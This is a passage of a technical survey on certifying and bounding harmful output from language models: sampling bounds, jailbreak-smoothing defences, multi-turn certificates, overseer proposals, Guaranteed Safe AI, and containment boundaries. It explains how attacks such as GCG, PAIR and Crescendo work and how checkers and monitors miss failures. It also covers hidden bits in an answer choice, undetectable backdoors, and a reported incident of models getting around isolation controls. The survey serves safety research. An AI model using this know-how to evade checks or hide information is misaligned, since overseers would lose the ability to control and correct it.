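| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The single box contains all of these examples by construction, so running each classifier on the 10,000 examples would have shown that its single box fails, without any verification. That test doesn't necessarily settle the clustered version, because the clustering method can leave unusual examples out of every box.

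Even a successful proof would have had limited value. Kezins and colleagues also built boxes from 9,900 of the examples and tested them on 100 new harmful records and 100 harmless ones. The single box for Llama contained only 23 of the new harmful records, so a proof over that box would not have covered most of them. The box for GPT-2 contained 83, but its precision of 56% implies that it also contained about 65 of the harmless records, so a classifier that provably flagged everything in that box would flag a lot of harmless text.

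A probabilistic version of the method fits normal distributions to the harmful points and calculates what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The shares were 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raises BERT's share to 100%, but the classifier then also flags 59 of the 100 harmless test records. These percentages describe the fitted distribution, which is likely to be least accurate for unusual prompts.

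### What clean samples can show

Sampling works on models of any size and on models available only through an API. Nazeri and colleagues use a standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to estimate p, the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt is harmful.

The upper end of the interval is the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If the true probability is p, then n independent samples are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A two-sided 99% interval allows a 0.5% chance of error at each end, so after n clean samples its upper end U satisfies

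(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.005, which gives U = 1 − 0.005^(1/n)

For 10,000 clean samples, U, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses, is about 5.3 in 10,000. A model at that limit would produce about 530 harmful responses in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 5.3 million clean samples.

The 99% describes how often the method is right, so a developer who computed such intervals for 1,000 prompts could expect up to ten of them to miss the true value. Each interval also covers only its own prompt. A developer can instead draw prompts at random, for example from a log of real requests, but the bound then applies to the average failure rate across such requests. If one request in 100,000 always produces a harmful response, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random requests don't include it.

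### Proving that a model can fail

The lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval stays at zero until a harmful response appears. Nazeri and colleagues therefore developed a lower bound that holds with certainty and can be above zero even when none of the randomly sampled responses is harmful.

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which every branch adds a token. Suppose the three tokens leading to a branch have probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5, and the text up to that point is harmful. Since harmful text stays harmful when more tokens are added, the probability of a harmful response is at least their product, 10⁻⁵, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Each separate harmful branch adds its own probability to this lower bound.

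The search for harmful branches can use guesswork, because a wrong guess wastes computation but doesn't invalidate the bound. Nazeri and colleagues compute a "harmful" direction in the same way as a steering vector, from a model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. They then extend fairly probable branches whose activations point in that direction.

The tree search had a budget of about 1,000 tokens per setting on Microsoft's Phi-4 and small Llama models. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, but the tree search gave positive lower bounds on their probability in almost every setting, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. In one setting, the lower bound was 1.3 in a million, while the upper end of a 95% interval from random sampling was 10%, about 75,000 times higher.

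A lower bound on the probability of harmful output proves a violation only if it exceeds the probability that a developer is willing to accept. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ would concern few developers, but the true probability could be much higher, because the search may have found only a tiny part of the harmful branches. In most of the experiments, the judge counted a response as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so the proofs cover only the appearance of those words, which is a crude measure of harm.

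### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, defends against jailbreaks by making several copies of the prompt and randomly changing some characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked, and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

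The original certificate assumes that every attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working if k or more of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters, using two kinds of attack, GCG and PAIR. GCG uses gradients to find a string, often nonsense, and appends it to the request. PAIR has a language model reword the request until the attack works.

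Changing more characters made the attacks less successful, but their success rate levelled off above zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, one fitted curve is

success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On this curve, about 1.3% of attempts still succeed no matter how many characters change. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher rate, because its reworded requests still make sense with a few typos.

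Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the old assumption with a weaker one: after k or more changes, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. On the fitted curve, an ε of 5% requires six changes. Their certificate for a typical case then works as follows:

1. A prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The chance that at least six of the changes fall in the attack string is about 97.8%.
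2. A single copy therefore resists the attack with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%.
3. With ten copies, the probability that at least five resist is above 99.99%.

The last step depends on an accurate value of ε. The curve gives an average over many attack strings, but the guarantee for the vote requires a limit for each string. An average of 5% could mean that every string succeeds on one altered copy in 20, or that one string in 20 succeeds on every copy. In the second case, the defence fails against 5% of attacks no matter how many copies vote. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the string to the defence. A developer has to fit ε again for each model and type of attack, so the result covers new attacks only insofar as they resemble the old ones.

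Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to avoid assumptions about the attack. Their defence hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and takes a vote across the copies on whether to refuse. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every token the attacker replaced. For these copies, the model receives exactly the input it would have received without the attack. For the rest, we can assume the worst case, that the model always complies.

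If the model refuses the original prompt on a share A of the copies and complies on a share B, it refuses the attacked prompt on at least A − (1 − ρ) of them and complies on at most B + (1 − ρ). Refusal therefore keeps its majority if

A − B > 2(1 − ρ)

This argument is valid however the attacker chose the tokens. However, the published theorem requires only that A − B be above 1 − 2ρ, while its proof requires A − B to be above 2 − 2ρ. At the setting Cheng and colleagues recommend, each copy shows 70% of the user's tokens. If the attacker replaces one token, ρ is 0.3 and the proof requires a margin above 1.4, but A − B can never exceed 1. No certificate is possible in this case because the replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, so the attacker wins the vote if the model complies whenever that token is present.

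Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report that the model provably withstands an average of 14.6 changed tokens against GCG at this setting. That figure is too high even under the published condition. With the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence that they used, the condition allows at most seven replaced tokens, and only if every copy gives the same answer.

Valid certificates are possible if each copy shows fewer tokens. When each copy shows 10% of the tokens, the condition from the proof allows up to six replaced tokens in a long prompt, but the model's score on MMLU falls to 34%, compared with 68% at 90%. The argument also compares prompts position by position, so it doesn't directly cover a string that the attacker adds.

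The defence may still work well in practice, as it reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% in the tests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes another defence of this type, which doesn't need access to a model's internals. It also presents a theoretical analysis meant to apply to smoothing defences in general.

### Guarantees for whole conversations

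An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least 0.95, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for 10 turns with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For 20 turns, the bound is about 0.36.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on this multiplication. They represent each conversation so far as a list of numbers and group conversations into clusters called modes. Their bound uses one safety probability for turns that stay within a mode and another for turns that move between modes, and it assumes the worst possible sequence of modes. In their example, a worst-case safety probability of 0.9 per turn gives a lower bound of 0.12 on the probability that all 20 turns are safe. If 17 of the turns stay within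 a mode at 0.98 and three change mode at 0.7, the bound rises to 0.24.

Among six models, GPT-4o had the highest lower bounds on the probability of completing a conversation without failure, at 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. Vicuna-7B had the lowest, at 0.28 and 0.08. GPT-4o's ten-turn bound is still consistent with failure in up to 68% of conversations.

The guarantee covers only small edits to a fixed series of messages, up to five characters per message in the main tests. It doesn't cover an attack such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful one. Liu, Chong and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, but theirs followed fixed templates, whereas the original Crescendo adapts to the model's answers. GPT-4o stayed safe through ten turns in 62% of these trials, above its bound. Liu, Chong and colleagues cite near-perfect success rates for the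 original Crescendo against commercial models in fewer than ten turns.

The guarantee for small edits also has a problem. The theorem requires the worst probability over every conversation in a mode and every permitted edit, but the researchers estimate it from about 100 random samples per mode. A message of 40 letters has more than six trillion versions with exactly five letters replaced, and an attacker needs only one that works. The samples can support a claim about random typos, but the worst-case probability could be much lower than the estimate.

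The modes may not cover enough conversations either. The theorem requires them to include every safe state a conversation can reach. The researchers found the modes by clustering 500 safe conversations and set each cluster's radius to include 90% of its members. About a tenth of those conversations therefore lie outside their own cluster's radius, and conversations with an attacker could be even further away.

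### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), who both worked at the Alignment Research Center, study how accurately one can estimate the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce, without seeking a proof.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a model output a particular token. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always choose the highest-scoring next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in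 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the output appears only when two particular tokens occur together, each with probability 1/1,000, so its true probability is one in a million. If we sample each token with probability 1/2 instead, the output appears in a quarter of the samples. Each success is then weighted by (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million, so the average is one in a million.

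The simpler version of importance sampling uses gradients to find input tokens that tend to raise the target token's score, and samples those tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can miss outputs that depend on a combination of tokens. The other version takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target token a higher score.

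Importance sampling must still find some inputs that produce the output. This is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, and it would fail on the RSA-2048 example. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried two methods that extrapolate from ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses that distribution to calculate the probability that the target has the highest score.

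The other method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activation on each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other, as if the two were independent. The 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near one in a billion. If the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large once in 1,000 inputs, the estimate is one in a million even if no sampled input made both large. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If no real input makes both large, the true probability is zero and the method has counted spurious failures.

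Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the scoring penalizes underestimates more. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. The pattern was the same on four distributions that the researchers had set aside until they finished developing the methods. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real catastrophe.

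Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. Doing this with importance sampling would amount to ordinary adversarial training, but using extrapolation could also reduce failures for which nobody has found an example.

A very low average probability of failure does not rule out failure in the worst case. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, all equally likely. Each string has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so a failure probability of one in a billion would still leave more than 10³⁹ failing strings. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one of them. The average is more useful when the attacker cannot choose the input. For example, if no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in real use as in the test distribution, the failure probability can rise by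 at most a factor of 1,000.

Later work has improved the estimates, but they are still not bounds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each requiring a higher score than the last. If one input in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. The paper also introduces a family of scoring rules for evaluating estimates, since underestimates can hide failures and overestimates can waste auditing effort.

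Nazeri and colleagues mention related methods for harmful responses. Angell and colleagues (2026) sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the ordinary version would fail. Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a predictor of harm to guide the sampling. Like Wu and Hilton's methods, these have no guarantee of accuracy.

### How the claims compare

None of these results puts a useful upper limit on harmful output over all the prompts a user might write. The table lists them from the strongest claim to the weakest, starting with results that hold with certainty and ending with unproved estimates.

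| Method | Quantity | Cases covered | What the claim depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in a safety classifier (Kezins and colleagues) | Lowest score | Every point in a box of final-layer inputs | Only the choice of box | Every box configuration fails |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Lower bound on the probability of harm | One prompt | The judge of harm | About 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶, and it can't show safety |
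| Hidden tokens (Cheng and colleagues), with the condition from the proof | Whether refusal keeps its majority | All replacements of a few tokens in one prompt | Random copies, with 99.9% confidence | No certificate at the recommended setting |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | Upper bound on the probability of harm | One prompt, or an average over prompts | Independent samples, with 99% confidence | 5.3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean samples |
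| SmoothLLM with a fitted ε (Kumarappan and Mehrotra) | Probability that the vote defeats an attack | Attacks like those already measured | ε holds for each attack string, and the attacker doesn't adapt | Above 99.99% in the worked case |
| Multi-turn bounds (Liu, Chong and colleagues) | Probability of staying safe for several turns | Edits of up to five characters per message | Random edits are as bad as the worst ones | At best 0.55 for five turns |
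| Fitted distributions (Kezins and colleagues) | Share scoring above the main threshold | A curve fitted to harmful examples | The curve describes new harmful text | 55% to 90% |
| Rare-output estimates (Wu and Hilton) | Average probability of one output token | Random inputs from a chosen distribution | The search or extrapolation is accurate | More accurate than plain sampling, but no bound |

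## Proposals for certifying that a large model has no catastrophic behaviour

Certifying a large model is difficult because nobody has a formula that defines catastrophic behaviour, and nobody can compute a useful bound on what such a model will do. Some researchers propose replacing the formula with a trusted judge. Others propose proving something about a simpler object than the model, or accepting an estimate instead of a proof.

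### A slow model of the overseer as the specification

In 2018, Christiano thought that specification seemed, at first sight, more likely to be an unfixable problem than computational complexity. He suggested, among other things, relying on an overseer who can recognise a catastrophic action. A verifier can't bound a person's judgement, but developers could train a model of the overseer and verify the deployed model against that.

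This shifts the problem to trusting the overseer model, which Christiano thought was slightly easier because the overseer doesn't have to run in deployment. It can therefore be much slower than the deployed model, and verification could transfer the overseer's reliability to the faster model.

He hoped to build stronger overseers by amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model and combines the answers. Together, the two ideas give a procedure like this:

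1. Start with a model M₀ that people trust to imitate a careful person on simple questions.
2. Build a slow overseer in which M₀ splits each question into, say, ten parts and consults ten copies of itself.
3. Train a fast model M₁, and verify that it never does anything that the slow overseer would judge catastrophic.
4. Treat M₁ as trusted, build a more capable overseer from copies of it, and repeat.

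Without the fast replacements, six rounds of splitting would take about a million calls to M₀ per question. To make M₀ trustworthy, Christiano suggested limiting it to a small range of questions, using a weaker model that is easier to guarantee, or replacing the person with a few explicit rules of reasoning.

The argument has three premises: M₀ is reliable, every verification succeeds, and an overseer built from verified models is reliable too. The last premise doesn't follow from the other two. Step 3 proves that M₁ does nothing catastrophic, but M₁ may still give wrong answers, and an overseer that relies on wrong answers might approve something it should reject.

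A commenter on Christiano's post doubted the verification step. Most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, but every verdict from this overseer takes substantial resources. The commenter expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more verdicts than training does, and expected the ratio to grow in more complex environments. Developers would also have to extend the specification to every possible input, although they could consult the real overseer about only a few.

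Christiano replied that verification might not add much overhead if the property is easy and the useful behaviour is hard. By "easy" he meant, for example, that the property holds for a randomly initialised model, or for some model close to any given one. The commenter agreed that in that case the objection was not a clear obstacle.

A rule against breaking into computers seems easy in this sense, since a random network only writes gibberish, which wouldn't break into a computer. Certified training also somewhat supports the reply, because it barely reduced accuracy on digit classifiers with plenty of slack. But slack doesn't help with the commenter's point about extending the specification. If M₀ misjudges some strange input, a correct proof will carry the mistake over to M₁.

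The number of verdicts may also be the wrong measure of how much computation certification takes, because a bound method works from the formula for the failure score and doesn't use verdicts. Here that formula includes the slow overseer, which consists of many language model runs that pass text to one another, and even one run is hard to bound with current methods.

### Searching against a catastrophe-checker

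In Christiano's "verification without specification", an adversary searches for a description of a situation that a catastrophe-checker flags. If a thorough search finds none, developers would conclude that the model is safe.

If the adversary finds no description that the checker condemns, this shows that the model has no catastrophic behaviour only if each possible catastrophe is covered by a permitted description that the checker would condemn and the adversary would find. When the checker is a person or a large trained model, developers can find out how it judges a description only by submitting that description to it, so they can't compute a certified bound.

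Suppose the adversary can find no more failures in the final model. The remaining probability of catastrophe in deployment is

P(catastrophe) = u + m + s

where u is the probability of a catastrophe that no permitted description covers, m is the probability of one that some descriptions cover but the checker approves them all, and s is the probability of one that the checker would have condemned if the adversary had found the right description. A certificate would prove that all three are zero. Tests can only show that they are probably small, and only if the test cases resemble deployment. Christiano didn't spell out the "subtle statistical interpretation" he had in mind, but this sum is one way to understand it.

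The checker's false alarms don't invalidate the conclusion and, like spurious failures, only make a safe model harder to approve. Its misses are more serious. Suppose testers write 1,000 descriptions that do cover catastrophes, and the checker flags all of them. Its miss rate on such descriptions could still be about 0.5%, by the Clopper-Pearson method with the same 99% interval as before.

Training against the checker can make its misses matter much more. If a model starts with 200 kinds of catastrophic failure and the checker misses one of them, training may remove the other 199, so that the checker misses every failure that is left. A low average miss rate before training is therefore not enough. Developers would have to limit the checker's misses on the trained model, over every description that the adversary could reach.

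Christiano saw the same danger in training against interpretability tools, which show what a model is doing internally. After many rounds, training might remove only the failures that people can understand. He advised developers without great faith in their tools to treat any potential catastrophe they found as a near miss and seriously rework the project. He hoped to miss fewer failures by using an overseer considerably smarter than the model under test, and thought amplification might supply one. He didn't consider any of his answers to the specification problem satisfactory on its own.

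### Guaranteed Safe AI

Seventeen researchers set out a more formal programme in 2024. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

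Most of the verification work described so far concerns a network's outputs, but harm depends on what those outputs cause. The world model makes it possible to state a claim about consequences, such as "this dose will not injure the patient". The verifier can also check each proposed output instead of the network that produced it. This avoids having to bound a transformer, because no one needs to understand the network as long as nothing it proposes takes effect without a proof.

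Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Testing that uses a model's internal states to look for failures is level 5, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not covered.

Even a correct proof that a policy is safe depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

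Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence is safe for humans before making it, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

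A reply to such criticisms, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that the outcomes it allows include whatever actually happens. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. A sound relaxation of a neural network must contain the network's possible outputs in the same way.

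For DNA, the reply suggests proving something much narrower than "safe for humans". A verifier could pair every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect a human. The test would reject some useful gene therapies. It is far more manageable than simulating a human body, but it still needs a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pair, and it covers only this one kind of harm.

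An over-approximation can also be too loose to prove anything. Suppose the world model has to predict what people will do after reading a message. If it allows for any reaction, no message can be proved harmless, and if it excludes some reactions, someone has to justify the exclusions. The reply accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individuals do. It recommends using the approach in areas where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

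Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but a planner needs to predict only what matters to its own plan, whereas a safety proof needs a model that includes every harmful outcome and that people can check.

A more capable system might hide something harmful in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 answers meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of hidden information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that no other answer meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which limits the hidden information to one bit. Many useful tasks have no unique answer, so the essay also allows a weaker rule that limits the number of hidden bits.

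### What became of the programme

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. The largest test of this idea is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

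The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the work because, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he had come to expect ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

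It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will focus first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

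Much of the work now uses AI to prove that other software is correct. That could make it harder for a misbehaving agent to break into anything, but it doesn't certify the agent. This work relies on one of the original proposal's better arguments, that people don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. People still have to check the specification themselves, and Ammann expects this to need new tools as the volume of AI-written proofs grows.

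### Proving a filter on actions

The loosest sound relaxation of a model is to assume that it might output anything. If a surrounding program blocks every harmful action even under that assumption, a verifier can ignore the model's weights and check only the surrounding program, which is ordinary software.

Formal verification is feasible for small programs. Ammann cites an American defence research programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with program size.

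*Containment Verification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. All of an agent's effects on the outside world must pass through a verified boundary, which allows only certain types of action. Such a boundary could block connections to any machine not on an approved list. Proving that it does so wouldn't require defining a break-in or assuming anything about the agent's goals.

The guarantee fails if the agent can act without going through the boundary. *Containment Verification* lists several things its theorem doesn't cover unless the boundary mediates them, including direct calls to other code, file or network access, and operating system or hardware faults. This is a serious gap for capable agents. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them.

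The theorem also describes a mathematical model of the boundary, which may differ from the Python program that actually runs. Another problem is that a specification can be trivially true. A safety rule that applies to no reachable situation is easy to prove but protects nobody, as with the stop-sign detector that never answers "yes". *Containment Verification* acknowledges that its checks can miss this, and proposes an extra one to confirm that each rule applies to something.

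Even a perfect boundary can let false messages through. The proof doesn't cover deception or manipulation, because these depend on what a message means to its reader. Developers could add a trained classifier to judge meaning, but they would then have to verify the classifier, which is itself a neural network. In the safety-classifier study, every box contained a point that the classifier missed.

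A strict filter may also block too much useful work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a more flexible design, the black-box simplex architecture. It pairs an advanced controller that nobody understands with a simple backup that engineers trust. The verifier checks only that the backup could still rescue the system.

Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 100, and the backup can always prevent this if it takes over at 90 or below. The advanced controller can raise the level by at most 3 per step. At 86, one more step can raise it to at most 89, which is safe, but two could raise it to 92. The system therefore allows one more step and then switches to the backup. The proof only has to cover the next two steps, however complicated the advanced controller is.

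This works for a tank because the backup can stop the water from rising. Once an agent has published a stolen password, no backup can make it secret again. The filter has to identify such actions as harmful before the agent takes them.

### Proofs from a model's mechanism

Understanding how the model works could also shorten the proof. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the algorithm that a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such explanations into proofs about 151 tiny transformers.

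Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head and no perceptron. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 20, 20, 21, the largest number gets about 53% of the attention, while in 10, 10, 10, 21 it gets nearly all of it. The hard cases are sequences where other numbers are close to the largest, and a proof can concentrate on them.

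The proofs give a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences. The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. A shorter one treats the parts of the model separately and checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, then shows that these cover the rest. The proof has to assume the values that would make the model perform worst for anything the explanation leaves out.

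The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| What the proof does | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks sequences of up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation to avoid checking these one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores and the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 61.0% |

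The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Several of the shorter proofs gave almost worthless bounds, as low as 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, but no explanation was completely faithful.

These bounds apply to an average, whereas ruling out catastrophe requires a guarantee for every sequence. That would take a proved accuracy above 99.99999%, which is impossible here because a model with the average accuracy gets about 13,000 sequences wrong. The method could in principle prove a different property that does hold for every sequence, since the same kind of theorem works for any score that someone can write down.

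Gross and colleagues identify the main difficulty as errors with no structure that anyone can describe. Suppose a model has 100 leftover terms, each of which shifts the output by 0.1 up or down. If their signs are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for all the signs being the same, which gives 10. In a deeper model, these allowances compound and can soon make the bound useless, much as slack accumulates in CROWN.

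A better explanation would leave fewer such terms, but some parts of a trained network may be noise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a more modest use for compact proofs, which is to judge explanations. An explanation that gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound has probably captured more of what the model does. The paper lists two later studies that use this method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

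### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments treat leftover errors differently. They estimate a quantity from a network's weights, assuming that its parts are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. In the example of the 100 terms, this would give a typical shift of about 1 instead of a maximum of 10. The estimate changes if someone later finds that the terms tend to point the same way.

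The two-input network from the section on bounds, with output f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this can work. Suppose the inputs are now independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and failure means an output above 4. Then f has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.17. If f were normally distributed, the probability of failure would be about 0.7%.

But f is skewed, with a longer tail on the high side. A standard correction for skewness raises the estimate to 2.6%, and the exact answer is 2.5%. Neither estimate required running the network on any sample, but the first was too low by a factor of more than three, and nothing in its calculation indicated the error.

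*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for much larger networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary network without attention. The method uses cumulants to track the distribution of activations from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the means and covariances, and later ones measure skewness and finer departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

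For wide networks with random weights, a version of the method provably reaches a given average error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of units in a layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires the target error to be small enough. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, because sampling is weakest on rare events.

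The estimate also has a gradient, so developers can train a network to lower it. Wu and colleagues tried this on a simple task, training one network to imitate another with random weights. They hope such training could eventually make catastrophes much less likely, including those that would never appear in a sample.

The method may not work on trained networks, because training creates relations among the weights that a random network doesn't have, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on one of them. Wu and colleagues also expect the error to grow with depth, though they haven't proved exactly how. The method needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments, but not for everything a user might type.

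Even an accurate estimate of the failure probability would be an average over inputs, so it wouldn't rule out a rare failure that an attacker could find. Training a model to lower an inaccurate estimate might also make the estimate less accurate, just as training against a checker can leave only the failures the checker misses. The case for heuristic arguments is that they may remain informative on networks far too large for proofs, and that people can correct them when they learn more.

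### Limits on any general verifier

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any finite formal verifier will leave some policy-compliant cases uncertified, however much computation it has. The argument applies when there is no upper limit on the cases' Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The verifier can still be sound, and a developer needs only one useful model that it can certify.

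Cryptography suggests a more practical limit. Dalrymple and colleagues cite 2021 work by Guo and colleagues on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Suppose no fast test can distinguish a network with such a backdoor from a clean one. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored network, so a fast one can hardly ever certify the clean network either, because doing so would distinguish the two. This rules out a fast, sound verifier that gives useful answers on arbitrary networks. Developers might still be able to train a network to be verifiable, because they can search for one that has a short proof and reject the rest. A buyer who doesn't trust the developer could demand the proof and would only have to check it.
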